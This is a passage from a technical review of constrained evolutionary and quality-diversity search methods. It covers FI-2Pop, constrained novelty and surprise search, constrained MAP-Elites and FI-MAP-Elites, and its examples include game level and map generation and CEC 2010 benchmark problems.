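| 1,900–1,999 | 0.045 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 2,900–2,999 | 0.086 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 3,900–3,999 | 0.050 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 4,900–4,999 | 0.013 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The infeasible population moved close to the boundary, as the argument predicts, and continued to add about three children per generation to the feasible population. Its members also improved on the objective, even though they were not selected for it. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this improvement to the steady arrival of infeasible children from good feasible parents.

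In one case during the run, the infeasible population preserved a useful combination of values that the feasible population lost. At the optimum, the four binary variables are 1, 1, 0 and 1. This combination first appeared in the feasible population in generation 20, in a solution with a poor objective value of 8.01, and soon vanished. In generation 26 it appeared in the infeasible population, where it persisted for most of the run. The two solutions are almost certainly related, because they have the same value for one continuous variable to 16 decimal places.

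The infeasible population can also show a designer how much a constraint limits the objective. In generation 236 it contained a solution with an objective value of 4.470, better than the feasible optimum. This solution broke only one constraint, reaching 4.87 where the limit was 4.64, so relaxing that limit by 5% would improve the objective by at least 2.4%. The designer may find this useful if the limit can be changed, as a budget can.

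All of this comes from one run on one problem. Kimbrough and colleagues call the run typical and say that FI-2Pop solves Yuan reliably, but they did not run a penalty method on it for comparison. Yuan also suits FI-2Pop unusually well, because the search concentrates on the boundary of the feasible region and the optimum lies there. Substituting the published optimum into the nine constraints shows that five are at their limits, to within rounding. The run cannot show how FI-2Pop would cope with an optimum in the interior.

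Under the no-free-lunch theorems, all black-box search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that this result does not apply when the constraints stay fixed and only the objective varies. FI-2Pop could therefore beat random search on average, but the proof does not show that it does.

### Searching for novelty

Because each population has its own score, a designer can replace one of the scores and leave the other alone. Novelty search, which selects solutions for being unlike earlier ones, is a natural candidate. It gives solution i the score

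ρ(i) = (1/k) Σ_j d(i, μ_j)

where μ_1, …, μ_k are the k solutions most similar to i, among both the current population and a record of earlier novel ones, and d measures how different two solutions are. A penalty does not fit this formula well. It could reduce the score of an infeasible solution, or it could reduce the distance between a feasible solution and an infeasible neighbour, and neither is obviously right. Two separate populations avoid the question, because the search never compares feasible solutions with infeasible ones.

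*Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) proposed two versions of constrained novelty search, both of which select feasible solutions for novelty. Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) selects infeasible solutions for small violations, as FI-2Pop does. Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) selects infeasible solutions for novelty too, using a separate record of past solutions, so they spread through the infeasible region and may find distant patches of feasible solutions.

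*Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2015) tested both more thoroughly on maps for strategy games. A map is feasible if every base has a path to every other base and to every resource, and its violation depends on the share of these pairs with no path. A repair step corrects the number of bases and resources. The distance between two maps is the share of tiles that differ. Out of a million random maps, 30,000 small, 852 medium and 10 large maps were feasible.

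Each method was run 50 times, with 100 solutions over 100 generations. The table gives the results for searches that created children mainly by combining two parents. Diversity is the average distance between the feasible maps at the end of a run.

| Method | Medium maps: runs that found a feasible map | Medium maps: diversity | Large maps: runs that found a feasible map | Large maps: diversity |
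|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 50 | 0.192 | 34 | 0.000 |
| Minimal criteria | 43 | 0.299 | 7 | 0.176 |
| FINS | 50 | 0.418 | 50 | 0.361 |
| FI2NS | 50 | 0.481 | 30 | 0.293 |

Plain novelty search found feasible maps but did not select for feasibility, so it usually ended with one or none. The minimal-criteria version gives every infeasible solution a score of zero, so it searches at random until it finds a feasible map, which it rarely did on large maps. When it succeeded, it ended with more feasible maps than the other methods, around 90 out of 100, but they were very similar.

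FINS was best on large maps, where it found its first feasible map after 8.5 generations on average. FI2NS found none in some runs and took about 60 generations in the others, which left it little time to diversify. On medium maps the delay was short, and FI2NS produced a more varied collection than FINS. It also beat FINS on small maps, by 0.523 to 0.467, but plain novelty search did equally well there.

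A further experiment supports this explanation. When Liapis and colleagues put one hand-made feasible map into the starting population, FI2NS overtook FINS on large maps as well, with a diversity of 0.431 against 0.360 for FINS. So FINS is the better choice when feasible solutions are hard to find, and FI2NS when the designer already has one or can easily find one.

These rankings depend heavily on how the search produces offspring. When it used only mutation, every method found a feasible large map in every run. The diversity of the minimal-criteria version rose from 0.176 to 0.540, almost the same as FINS (0.544) and slightly above FI2NS (0.523). FINS was still the fastest, finding its first feasible map after about 6 generations, while the others needed 17 to 20.

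Part of the improvement in diversity comes from how the study measures it. Mutation changes individual tiles, and the distance between two maps is the number of tiles that differ. Liapis and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a map and its mirror image would count as very different, although they play identically.

Both versions also depend on a rule that gives the feasible population at least half of all children, however small it is. On large maps, FI2NS ended its runs with an average of 44 feasible maps with the rule and 1.2 without it. Splitting a small population can leave too few solutions in either part. With only 20 solutions in total and mutation alone, the minimal-criteria version produced more diverse maps than either two-population method.

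Sentient Sketchbook uses FINS to suggest alternatives while a designer draws a map. The suggestions have to appear almost immediately, so finding feasible maps quickly matters more there than variety. In an earlier evaluation, when game-industry professionals were starting a map and lacked ideas, they preferred the novel suggestions to ones that maximized a quality score.

### Searching for surprise

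Novelty rewards a solution for differing from what the search has already produced, while surprise rewards it for differing from what the recent trend predicts. In *Constrained Surprise Search for Content Generation*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis used surprise to select feasible solutions when generating pairs of weapons for the shooting game *Unreal Tournament III*. Eleven numbers describe each weapon, including its rate of fire, damage and bullet speed.

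The checker is a simulated match between two computer-controlled players, one with each weapon, that lasts until they have scored 20 kills between them or 20 minutes have passed. A pair is feasible if it meets three conditions:

- The players reach 20 kills within the time limit.
- The kills are balanced, with an entropy of at least 0.9. If the entropy is in bits, a score of 13 to 7 passes and 14 to 6 fails.
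- The players kill themselves at most once.

Infeasible pairs compete on the sum of their scores for these conditions. For feasible pairs, the search maps where players died in each of the last two generations, then extends the change between the two maps by one step to predict the next. A pair scores well if its players die where the predicted map has few deaths.

Gravina and colleagues ran this search 25 times, with 50 weapon pairs and 50 generations. They compared it with a single population that maximized the sum of the three condition scores and with a two-population search that gave feasible pairs random scores. To measure variety, they grouped similar weapon pairs into clusters and counted the clusters.

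Surprise search ended with an average of 5.84 clusters, compared with 4.04 for the single population and 2.96 for random scores. Only the difference from random scores was statistically significant. The single population found more feasible pairs, 22.5 compared with 16.6, but these pairs were more alike. With all runs pooled, surprise search produced 146 clusters from 415 feasible pairs, while the single population produced 101 from 563.

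The comparison with the single population changes both the number of populations and what feasible solutions compete on, so we can't tell from it which change helped. Some form of separate treatment for infeasible pairs was still important. In preliminary tests, surprise search in a single population with no constraints never found a feasible pair.

Many of the pairs that counted as feasible did not reliably meet the constraints. Gravina and colleagues took a representative from each of surprise search's clusters and simulated it ten more times. The matches averaged 15.1 kills, below the required 20, and a balance of 0.87, below the required 0.9. Only the limit on self-inflicted deaths was still met on average. A single noisy match had decided whether a pair was feasible, so some pairs had passed by luck. The two-population design makes this worse in one respect, because it breeds infeasible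 solutions purely to pass the checker and gives each of their children another chance to pass by luck.

Even a correct average would not guarantee a fair match between people. One evolved weapon fires clusters of extremely slow explosive bullets that act as mines. It looked overpowered when a person tried it, though the bullets do not last long and work only when the opponent is near. The game's computer-controlled players have no strategy for laying mines, so their matches are weak evidence of how well the weapon would work for a person.

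### A comparison that FI-2Pop lost

Penalties can still beat FI-2Pop. In *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments*, Yiu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared both with WaveFunctionCollapse, a method that fills a map one tile at a time and, after each choice, rules out every tile that would no longer fit next to its neighbours. They used evolution to choose among the remaining tiles, so the search never had to learn which tiles fit together. An attempt ends with a score of −1,000 if any position has no valid tile left.

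FI-2Pop and the penalty method instead evolved whole maps directly and had to eliminate mismatched neighbours themselves. The task was to make a map in which the longest of all the shortest routes between two points had an exact target length. These are the shares of runs that succeeded, with a range where Yiu and colleagues tested two ways of encoding the tile choices:

| Target length | Penalty | FI-2Pop | WaveFunctionCollapse |
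|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 50 | 65% | 49% | 95–97% |
| 60 | 16% | 8% | 72–84% |
| 70 | 1% | 0% | 15–35% |

FI-2Pop beat the penalty only at the shortest length. Yiu and colleagues caution that giving every method a population of 48 may have disadvantaged FI-2Pop, which has to split its population in two. The penalty was also easy to set. It subtracted one point for each mismatch, and the objective subtracted one point for each tile by which the route missed its target, so a weight of 1 was a sensible guess. Kimbrough and colleagues' complaint that penalties have no natural scale applies less to problems like this.

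WaveFunctionCollapse won because it prevented most infeasible maps from arising, but it can prevent only violations that are visible locally. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (Rajesh, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) evolved the small example patterns from which the method learns which tiles belong together. This worked well for mazes, where good local patterns tend to produce connected paths. In dungeons that needed exactly one player, one key and one door, many levels still broke the rule. The method learns from two-by-two patches of tiles, so it cannot count the keys in a whole level. A designer who uses it still needs a checker for such rules and a way to handle levels that fail.

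## Constrained MAP-Elites: two populations in each cell

Constrained MAP-Elites puts FI-2Pop's two populations into every cell of an archive. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Talakat*, introduced it to generate levels for bullet hell games, in which the player has to dodge enormous numbers of bullets. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) later reused it for short scenes from *Super Mario Bros.*

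### Why plain MAP-Elites stalled

A Talakat level is a script with two parts. One part defines spawners, invisible objects that release bullets or more spawners, and sets their timing, angle and speed. The other defines the boss, which is the enemy the player faces, and lists events, such as replacing the spawners when the boss is down to half its health. The boss loses one point of health per frame whatever the player does, so a boss with 3,000 points makes a level of 3,000 frames.

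Since spawners can release other spawners, a short script can create a huge number of objects. If a spawner releases one copy of itself per frame and every copy does the same, their number doubles each frame and passes a million after 20 frames. When Khalifa and colleagues first tried ordinary MAP-Elites, some scripts created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second, which slowed the search too much to explore the space in a reasonable time.

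Whatever their score, these scripts used up time that the search needed for other levels, but they were not exploits. Khalifa and colleagues capped the number of spawners and kept levels that broke the cap in a separate population. A cap saves time only if the simulator stops scripts that exceed it, so theirs presumably did, although they don't describe this.

### The algorithm

Eleven lists of 23 whole numbers between 0 and 99 encode each level, and a grammar translates them into a script. The search works like this:

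1. Generate 100 random levels. Have a game-playing agent play each one, and store it in the cell that matches its descriptors, in either the feasible or the infeasible population.
2. Pick a cell at random, then pick a parent from it by rank, so that higher-scoring levels have a better chance.
3. With 70% probability, pick a second parent in the same way and combine the two. Otherwise, mutate one of the parent's lists. Parents stay in the archive.
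4. Have the agent play the new level, and store it as in step 1.
5. After 100 new levels, trim every cell that holds more than 50. Remove the lowest-scoring infeasible levels first, and remove feasible ones only when no infeasible ones are left.
6. Go back to step 2 until 24 hours have passed.

A child can end up in a different cell and a different population from its parent. Suppose an infeasible level has too few bullets, and a mutation doubles the number that one spawner releases. The child may meet the constraints and join a feasible population. Its bullets also cover more of the screen, so it may belong in a different cell.

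Khalifa and colleagues chose three descriptors that they expected to reflect difficulty. Entropy measures how varied the agent's inputs are, and rises the more often the agent starts, stops or changes direction. Risk counts the squares containing bullets near the agent, and distribution counts them across the whole screen. Each descriptor takes 11 values, which gives 11³ = 1,331 cells.

Infeasible levels have less protection here than in FI-2Pop, which reserves places for them. Both populations share the 50 places in a cell. If a cell holds 30 feasible and 20 infeasible levels and five new feasible ones arrive, trimming removes the five worst infeasible levels. Once a cell has 50 feasible levels, any infeasible child that lands there is removed at the next trimming.

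How much this mattered depended on the run. With the most capable agent, the search completed about 180 generations, or roughly 18,000 levels, which is enough to fill at most 27% of the cells. With the least capable agent, it completed about 1,700 generations, so many more cells could have filled.

### What the constraints block

A level is feasible if it meets two conditions:

- The number of spawners stays within the cap.
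- At least 10 bullets are on the screen in more than half of the frames.

The fitness of a feasible level depends only on how long the agent survives. Khalifa and colleagues recommend that game level generators in general use fitness only to measure playability and descriptors to capture the qualities that make levels different, so that nobody has to define a good level. If survival were the only requirement, a nearly empty level would score well, so the constraint on bullets is there to block this exploit.

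Even without that constraint, nearly empty levels could not have filled the whole archive, because they have few squares with bullets and would compete mainly in the cells for low risk and low distribution. The constraint is also easy to satisfy. A level that keeps ten bullets drifting along one edge of the screen is feasible, even though an agent could survive it by standing still.

For infeasible levels, the score is

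survival × share of frames that contain bullets

where survival is higher the less health the boss has left. FI-2Pop would ignore survival when ranking infeasible levels. Counting it could be useful, because an infeasible level that the agent can survive may have feasible children that it can survive. However, a level with fewer bullets is usually easier to survive, so the survival term can favour levels that are further from meeting the bullet constraint.

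The other term also fails to match the constraint, because it counts frames with any bullets, whereas the constraint requires ten. Suppose the agent survives two levels to the end, and full survival counts as 1. The first level has one bullet on the screen throughout, so it scores 1, the maximum. The second has ten bullets in 45% of the frames and none in the rest, so it scores 0.45. The first level ranks higher, even though it is far from feasible and the second is close.

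The score also leaves out the cap on spawners. If a script breaks only the cap, removing some of its excess spawners does not directly raise its score, even though these were the scripts that had stalled plain MAP-Elites.

### What the runs produced

The agent uses A* search to look ahead through possible moves. It tries above all to avoid dying, and it prefers positions that are close to the emptiest part of the screen and where it could stand still safely for a few frames.

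Khalifa and colleagues weakened the agent to imitate players with limited dexterity and strategy. For dexterity, they made it repeat each action for a random number of frames, with a standard deviation of 10 frames for low dexterity, 6 for medium and 2 for high. For strategy, they limited its computing time to 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds per frame. Combining these settings gave nine agents, each with its own 24-hour run.

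At first the agents could survive few of the levels to the end, but that number grew over the generations. High-dexterity agents ended up with more high-entropy levels, which demand a lot of movement. Khalifa and colleagues say that any level from the high-dexterity runs with an entropy above 5 was probably too hard for a low-dexterity agent. The weakest agent's run lasted almost ten times as many generations as the strongest agent's, which supports their claim. But they report no test of the weaker agents on these levels, which would have settled the question.

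The strategy setting made no visible difference to any of the three descriptors. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the gap between 40 and 80 milliseconds may be too small, or that planning affects levels in ways the descriptors do not measure. They saw some signs of such unmeasured effects. One level from a high-strategy run starts with an empty screen and then fills the left side with bullets, so an agent that does not look far enough ahead fails to reach the right side in time. Distribution was a poor guide to difficulty, because survivable levels were about equally common at each of its values.

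The search found far fewer survivable levels with the medium-dexterity, medium-strategy agent than with any other agent, including weaker ones. Khalifa and colleagues could not find the cause, and suggest that the population may have failed to mutate favourably. One run per agent is not enough to distinguish bad luck from a real weakness of the algorithm. The smaller differences between the other runs may also be due to chance.

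The results show that constrained MAP-Elites can produce varied, survivable levels, but not that it needed two populations to do so. Khalifa and colleagues give no figures for their failed attempt with plain MAP-Elites. They also did not test plain MAP-Elites with a cap that rejects scripts with too many spawners, which might have been enough to fix the slowdown. They report no run without the bullet constraint, so we don't know how many cells nearly empty levels would have filled.

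### Two populations per cell or two archives

Another way to store infeasible solutions is to keep them in a separate archive, as Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis proposed with FI-MAP-Elites in *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments*. The feasible and infeasible archives each hold one elite per cell, and the search picks parents from the two in turn. Each child goes to the archive that matches its feasibility, where it competes on fitness if it is feasible and on closeness to feasibility if it is not.

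Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues used two populations in each cell for the dungeon tool described earlier. They first presented their algorithm, Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites, in *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2019). The algorithm picks parents differently from Talakat's version, breeding the two populations separately and equally often.

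| | Talakat | Dungeon tool | FI-MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in each cell | up to 50 levels of both kinds | up to 25 rooms | one feasible and one infeasible layout |
| Choice of parents | random cell, then by rank | five from each population per generation | from each archive in turn |
| What displaces an infeasible solution | any overflow in its cell | overflow, if its score is low | a less infeasible solution |

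Sfikas and colleagues point out that FI-MAP-Elites is almost the same as constrained MAP-Elites limited to one solution per population in each cell. The difference is that infeasible solutions keep their places no matter how many feasible ones the search finds. Half of all new solutions also still have infeasible parents, which may be wasteful late in a run if those parents rarely produce good feasible children.

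Cells that hold more solutions are safer when the evaluation is noisy. Talakat's agents repeat actions at random, so an agent may survive a hard level by luck. If each cell had only one place, that level could replace a more reliable one, but with 50 places both can stay. However, the search then has more stored solutions to choose from, so it breeds from each one less often.

Separate archives also allow different descriptors or a coarser grid for infeasible solutions, though Sfikas and colleagues tested neither. This could matter because descriptors may mean little for an infeasible solution. In their room layouts, a missing room is given a compactness of zero, which makes the descriptor computable but gives no information about the room that a later mutation might add. An infeasible parent's cell may therefore poorly predict the cells of its feasible children.

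### Telling an impossible cell from an unexplored one

Sfikas and colleagues tested FI-MAP-Elites on floor plans for games. The designer draws a graph of rooms and connections and gives each room a target area. A feasible plan must include every room in one piece, place connected rooms next to each other with a door between them, leave passages wide enough to walk through and keep each room's area close to its target. It must also meet two conditions on the underlying grid. The descriptors are the compactness of the whole plan and the average compactness of its rooms.

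Counting broken constraints gave the search too little guidance in preliminary tests, so Sfikas and colleagues gave partial credit for each constraint and averaged the results. If four of five rooms are present, for example, that constraint scores 0.8. The error in a room's area is

E = 1 − min(A, T) / max(A, T)

where A is the actual area and T the target, and it must be below 0.4. A room with a target of 8 units passes with 5 units (E = 0.375) and fails with 4 (E = 0.5).

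A feasible plan's fitness is the average of 1 − E over its rooms. Fitness and the area constraint therefore measure the same thing, so improving a plan's fitness tends to move it away from that constraint's boundary.

The experiments covered 34 room graphs on three types of grid, with ten runs of 524,288 evaluations each. One grid had fixed squares, another had fixed hexagons, and the third was a Voronoi grid, whose irregular tiles change shape as mutations move the points that define them. Every mutation damaged part of a plan and then tried to repair it, so repair helped the search reach feasibility alongside the separate archive for infeasible plans.

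| Grid | Runs with a feasible plan in the first 100 evaluations | Average evaluations to the first feasible plan | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 75% | 430 | 38% |
| Hexagonal | 78% | 102 | 37% |
| Voronoi | 12% | 4,370 | 53% |

Feasible plans were hardest to find on the Voronoi grid, but that grid ended with the highest coverage, so a slow start is not a good reason to expect a sparse archive.

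More than 60% of the cells stayed empty on the square and hexagonal grids. Sfikas and colleagues think that most of these cells are impossible to fill, because coverage barely rose after about 250,000 evaluations and most runs filled the same cells. On the Voronoi grid, coverage was still rising at the end and the runs differed more. Agreement between runs is useful evidence that a cell is impossible to fill, but it isn't proof, because all the runs used the same mutations and repairs and may have failed to reach the same feasible plans.

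The infeasible population can also help explain why a cell has no feasible solutions. If the cell contains infeasible solutions, its descriptor values are attainable, and the constraints may be what rules out feasible ones. If both populations are empty, the descriptor values may be incompatible, or the search may not have reached the cell yet.

In one run of the dungeon tool, Alvarez and colleagues sorted rooms into 25 cells by symmetry and by the number of patterns such as ambushes and guarded treasure. Eight cells were empty at generation 3,722, two at generation 5,864 and one at generation 7,088. The remaining empty cell was for rooms with the highest values of both descriptors. It had no infeasible rooms either, so the constraint had not rejected any room stored there. The other cells had taken thousands of generations to fill, so this one might have filled later too.

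### Searching alongside a designer

The dungeon tool runs while a designer edits a room. It starts with 1,000 mutated copies of that room and shows the best feasible room from each cell as a suggestion. In the experiments, every 100 generations it also mutated all the stored rooms and added the designer's latest version unchanged. The designer can switch descriptors at any time, and the tool then sorts the existing rooms into new cells.

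An infeasible room's score depends on how many of its tiles are unreachable from the doors. This score follows FI-2Pop more closely than Talakat's does. The constraint also closes a loophole in the linearity descriptor, which is higher when there are fewer paths between the doors. A designer who asks for a linear room probably wants a single corridor, but Alvarez and colleagues note that a room with no paths between its doors also has high linearity. Such a room is infeasible, so it cannot appear as a suggestion.

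They compared the algorithm with the tool's previous search, which maximized fitness without an archive. Both ran for 5,000 generations. Coverage here is the share of the descriptor space in which a search generated any rooms, averaged over all seven descriptors, including those the search was not using.

| Search | Average fitness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Previous search, no archive | 0.92 | 22.5% |
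| Archive with two descriptors | 0.89 | 36.5% |
| Archive with all seven descriptors | 0.78 | 51.7% |

With two descriptors, the archive gave much more variety for a small loss of fitness. Using all seven increased the number of cells from 25 to 78,125, and average fitness dropped further. The previous search stopped producing new rooms after 13 generations, while the archive search kept producing them until the end, though much more slowly after about 1,000 generations.

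The previous search already used FI-2Pop, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an archive to a method with two populations. It does not show whether an archive works better with two populations than with one.

A designer's edits can help when the search slows down. Alvarez, Font and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Interacting with MAP-Elites*, replayed three recorded design sessions and ran the search for 100 generations after each edit. In one session, half the grid stayed empty until the twelfth edit moved the designer's room into it, and the search then quickly filled that region with good rooms. Average coverage of the two descriptors in use was 70.9%, compared with 52.4% in the earlier experiments, where the designer's room never changed.

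The empty half had looked as if its descriptor values might be incompatible, which is a reason not to read too much into empty cells. But the study had no control run without the adaptation to the designer. The researchers also recorded the sessions themselves, and say the tool still needs testing with other users.

Designers do not always want higher coverage. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023), the user repeatedly picks one of four apartment layouts. The search then breeds only from a 9 × 9 window of cells around that choice, in both the feasible and the infeasible archive. Sfikas and colleagues compared this with ordinary FI-MAP-Elites using 12 simulated users with different tastes.

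After ten choices, FI-MAP-Elites had significantly higher coverage for all 12 users. However, the version that offered layouts from the corners of the window produced layouts that, on average, suited the user's taste significantly better, again for all 12. The best fitness did not differ significantly. Both searches used two archives, so this experiment does not test the storage method either.

### Choosing infeasible parents by their children's fitness

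Alvarez and colleagues suspected that their search slowed down because it picked cells at random. Gallotta and colleagues changed both how the search picks cells and how it scores infeasible solutions. They added their surrogate to constrained MAP-Elites, using a 32 × 32 grid with the ship's proportions as descriptors. The surrogate scores infeasible spaceships by the predicted fitness of their feasible children.

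They also tried a greedier rule that selects the cells with the highest fitness in each population. Each method ran for 50 generations with 20 random seeds. The table shows results for the version of the surrogate that predicts the children's average fitness. In the last row, a bandit, which is a simple learning rule, switched between ways of picking cells and versions of the surrogate during the run to try to raise both fitness and coverage.

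| Infeasible score | Choice of cells | Best fitness | Mean fitness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | random | 2.584 | 1.295 | 0.062 |
| Surrogate | random | 2.585 | 1.296 | 0.058 |
| Standard | greedy | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Surrogate | greedy | 2.797 | 1.877 | 0.043 |
| Surrogate | bandit | 2.753 | 1.381 | 0.060 |

The surrogate alone made almost no difference to fitness. Mean fitness rose from about 1.29 to 1.88 only when Gallotta and colleagues added greedy selection. They did not run greedy selection with the standard infeasible score, so the gain may come from greedy selection alone or from combining it with the surrogate.

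Such an interaction is plausible. When the search picks cells at random, an infeasible solution's score affects only its chances within its own cell. If most cells hold few infeasible solutions, a better score hardly changes which ones become parents. Greedy selection uses scores to choose between cells, so the surrogate has more influence. Checking whether this happened would require the missing run.

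Mean fitness also exaggerates the improvement, because a search can raise its mean by leaving weaker cells empty. The greedy search filled about 44 cells (coverage 0.043), roughly 30% fewer than the standard method's 63 or so (0.062). Multiplying mean fitness by the number of filled cells gives a QD-score of 82 for the standard method and 83 for the greedy one, though these scores are rough because a cell can hold several ships. The best ship's fitness did rise, from 2.58 to 2.80, so the greedy search did more than skip weak cells.

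The bandit is a better choice for a designer who wants variety. Its coverage was close to that of the standard method, its best ship was better, and its QD-score was roughly 85. All these searches left most of the grid empty, although the chosen descriptors allowed at most half of it to be filled. A designer who wants only one good ship may not need an archive, since standard FI-2Pop reached 2.89 in the same number of generations.

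### The missing comparison

None of the experiments above tests whether infeasible populations are worth the evaluations they use. Such a test would compare constrained MAP-Elites with single-population MAP-Elites on the same problem, with the same checker, mutations and number of evaluations. The single-population version could reject infeasible solutions or use Deb's rules. Sfikas and colleagues also did not compare FI-MAP-Elites with constrained MAP-Elites, so the choice between two archives and two populations per cell is based on argument rather than experiment.

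Recent work does not seem to have filled the gap. Yiu and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty usually beat FI-2Pop, but their experiments had no archive. *Diverse Level Generation via Machine Learning of Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2025) addresses a different storage problem, the number of cells. It describes strategy maps with 16 descriptors, so a full grid would have 65,536 cells even with only two intervals per descriptor. Its algorithm instead keeps 16 separate one-dimensional archives and places each new map in one of them at random.

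The infeasible score also has fewer kinds of violation to measure in that search. The search starts with only feasible maps, and its mutations never change the number of bases or resources, so they can break only the rule that paths must connect the bases and resources.

de Donato, Lanzi and Loiacono (2026), in *Procedural Generation of First Person Shooter Maps Using MAP-Elites*, managed without an infeasible population. In one of their four encodings, a constraint solver positions the rooms so that they do not overlap, and a further step adds corridors that connect them all. If the solver finds no valid arrangement, the search may discard the candidate. This suits a problem where a solver can enforce the rules directly. It would be harder to apply to Talakat, where the number of bullets on the screen emerges only as the script runs.

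## Using constraint violations as the axes of the archive

In Fioravanzo and Iacca's 2019 design, each constraint is an axis of the grid, and a solution's cell depends on how badly it breaks each constraint. For example, a bracket that is too heavy goes in a different cell from one that is too short. Neither can displace a feasible bracket, because feasible brackets go in other cells. The design can therefore keep infeasible solutions without a second population or archive.

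The design also differs from the methods above in its purpose, because Fioravanzo and Iacca wanted to show engineers, who can sometimes negotiate a limit, what they would gain by relaxing it.

### Five bins per constraint

They divided each axis into five bins by the size of the violation:

- zero
- above zero, up to 0.0001
- above 0.0001, up to 0.01
- above 0.01, up to 1
- above 1

Each cell keeps its fittest solution, as in ordinary MAP-Elites. The constraints serve as the descriptors, so the designer doesn't have to invent any. The designer can also choose a different tolerance for each constraint.

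Feasible solutions gather in one corner of the grid. They must fall in the zero bin of each inequality constraint and in one of the first two bins of each equality constraint, which has a tolerance of 0.0001. With two inequality constraints, one cell in 25 is feasible. With two of each kind, four cells in 625 are. High coverage therefore doesn't indicate success, because almost all the solutions in a full archive are infeasible.

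Each extra constraint multiplies the number of cells by five, so four constraints give 5⁴ = 625. The Yuan problem, with nine constraints, would need 1,953,125 cells, nearly ten times the 200,000 solutions that Fioravanzo and Iacca evaluated in each of their smaller runs. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that fine grids become computationally infeasible even with a moderate number of dimensions.

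Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest switching to CVT-MAP-Elites, a variant that splits the space into a fixed number of regions however many axes there are. But a region might then cross the edge of the feasible corner, and a slightly infeasible solution could displace a feasible one in the same region.

The grid also keeps very little variety among feasible solutions. If all the constraints are inequalities, every feasible solution has zero violation on every axis, so they all compete for one cell. A 1 kg bracket and a 1.9 kg bracket both meet the 2 kg limit, but the archive keeps only the better one. A designer who wants a choice of feasible brackets would have to add ordinary descriptors. Adding two, with ten intervals each, would increase the grid from 25 cells to 2,500.

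### What each constraint costs

Suppose the bracket's fitness is the load it can carry in kilograms. It must still weigh at most 2 kg and measure 30 cm. A finished archive might look like this, with wider bins than in the benchmark and invented loads:

| | Length within tolerance | Up to 1 cm off | 1 to 3 cm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 kg | 100 | 102 | 103 |
| Up to 0.1 kg over | 118 | 120 | 122 |
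| 0.1 to 0.5 kg over | 125 | 128 | 145 |

In the top row, breaking only the length rule gains at most 3 kg of load. In the first column, an extra 0.1 kg of weight gains 18 kg of load, but another 0.4 kg adds only 7 kg. A designer who can renegotiate one limit should therefore ask for a slightly higher weight limit.

In the bottom right cell, breaking both rules by the widest margins gains 45 kg, more than the 28 kg total of the separate gains (3 kg and 25 kg). Relaxing one limit at a time would not have revealed this interaction. Perhaps a longer bracket can reach a second fixing point but needs more metal to make use of it.

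FI-2Pop's infeasible population contained a similar clue about one constraint in the Yuan run, but the algorithm had no rule for keeping such solutions. An archive with constraint violations as its axes has a separate cell for every combination of violations.

These differences measure how much a constraint reduces performance only if the search has come close to the best solution in both cells. If a feasible bracket could carry 112 kg and the search missed it, the extra 0.1 kg adds 6 kg of capacity, not 18 kg. An error in the feasible corner matters most because the designer measures every gain from there.

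### The benchmark results

Fioravanzo and Iacca tested the design on 18 problems from a 2010 competition at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC), each with one to four constraints. They ran the search 25 times on each problem's 10-variable version, with 200,000 evaluations per run, and 25 times on its 30-variable version, with 600,000 per run. The first 2,000 solutions in every run were random.

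They tried three ways of producing new solutions: small mutations, larger mutations, and small mutations combined with crossover, which mixes two parents. The table shows the share of runs that found at least one feasible solution, with a range where the results differed. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2010 Competition* (Mallipeddi and Suganthan, 2010) gives the estimated share of the search space that is feasible.

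| Problems | Constraints | Feasible share, 10 variables | Successful runs, 10 variables | Successful runs, 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C7, C8 | inequalities only | 38% to 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| C14, C15 | inequalities only | 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| C18 | one of each kind | 0.001% | 80–92% | 100% |
| C2, C17 | two inequalities, one equality | about 0 | 36–52% | 24–64% |
| C9, C10 | one equality | about 0 | 0–44% | 0–48% |
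| C16 | two of each kind | about 0 | 8–16% | 0–8% |
| C3–C6, C11, C12 | at least one equality | about 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C13 | inequalities only | about 0 | 0% | 0% |

The perfect scores on the first five problems are little evidence of how well the search works. Even on C14 and C15, the 2,000 random solutions at the start of a run would include about six feasible ones. C13 also has only inequality constraints, but almost none of its search space is feasible, and every run failed. Success depends on how much of the space is feasible, and equality constraints usually leave almost none.

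C18 is a better test. With 10 variables, 200,000 random solutions would include about two feasible ones, so roughly 86% of runs would succeed by chance, and MAP-Elites did no better. With 30 variables, random sampling would succeed in at most about a quarter of runs, but MAP-Elites succeeded in all of them. It also beat chance on C2, where random sampling would succeed in less than 10% of the 10-variable runs. The estimates of feasible space are rough, but these gaps are large. The archive probably helps by keeping nearly feasible solutions in their own cells, where they can still become parents.

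Another explanation Fioravanzo and Iacca offer for the partial successes is that most of these problems have separable constraints. Each variable contributes to such constraints independently, which suits mutations that change each variable independently. This can't be the whole explanation, because C5 has two separable equality constraints and no run solved it.

Specialized algorithms did far better. εDEag, which uses the ε-constraint method, found a feasible solution in every run on every problem except the 30-variable version of C12, where it succeeded in 12% of runs. It estimates how each violation changes with the variables and uses these estimates to move solutions towards feasibility. The competition counted the evaluations needed for the estimates towards εDEag's evaluation budget.

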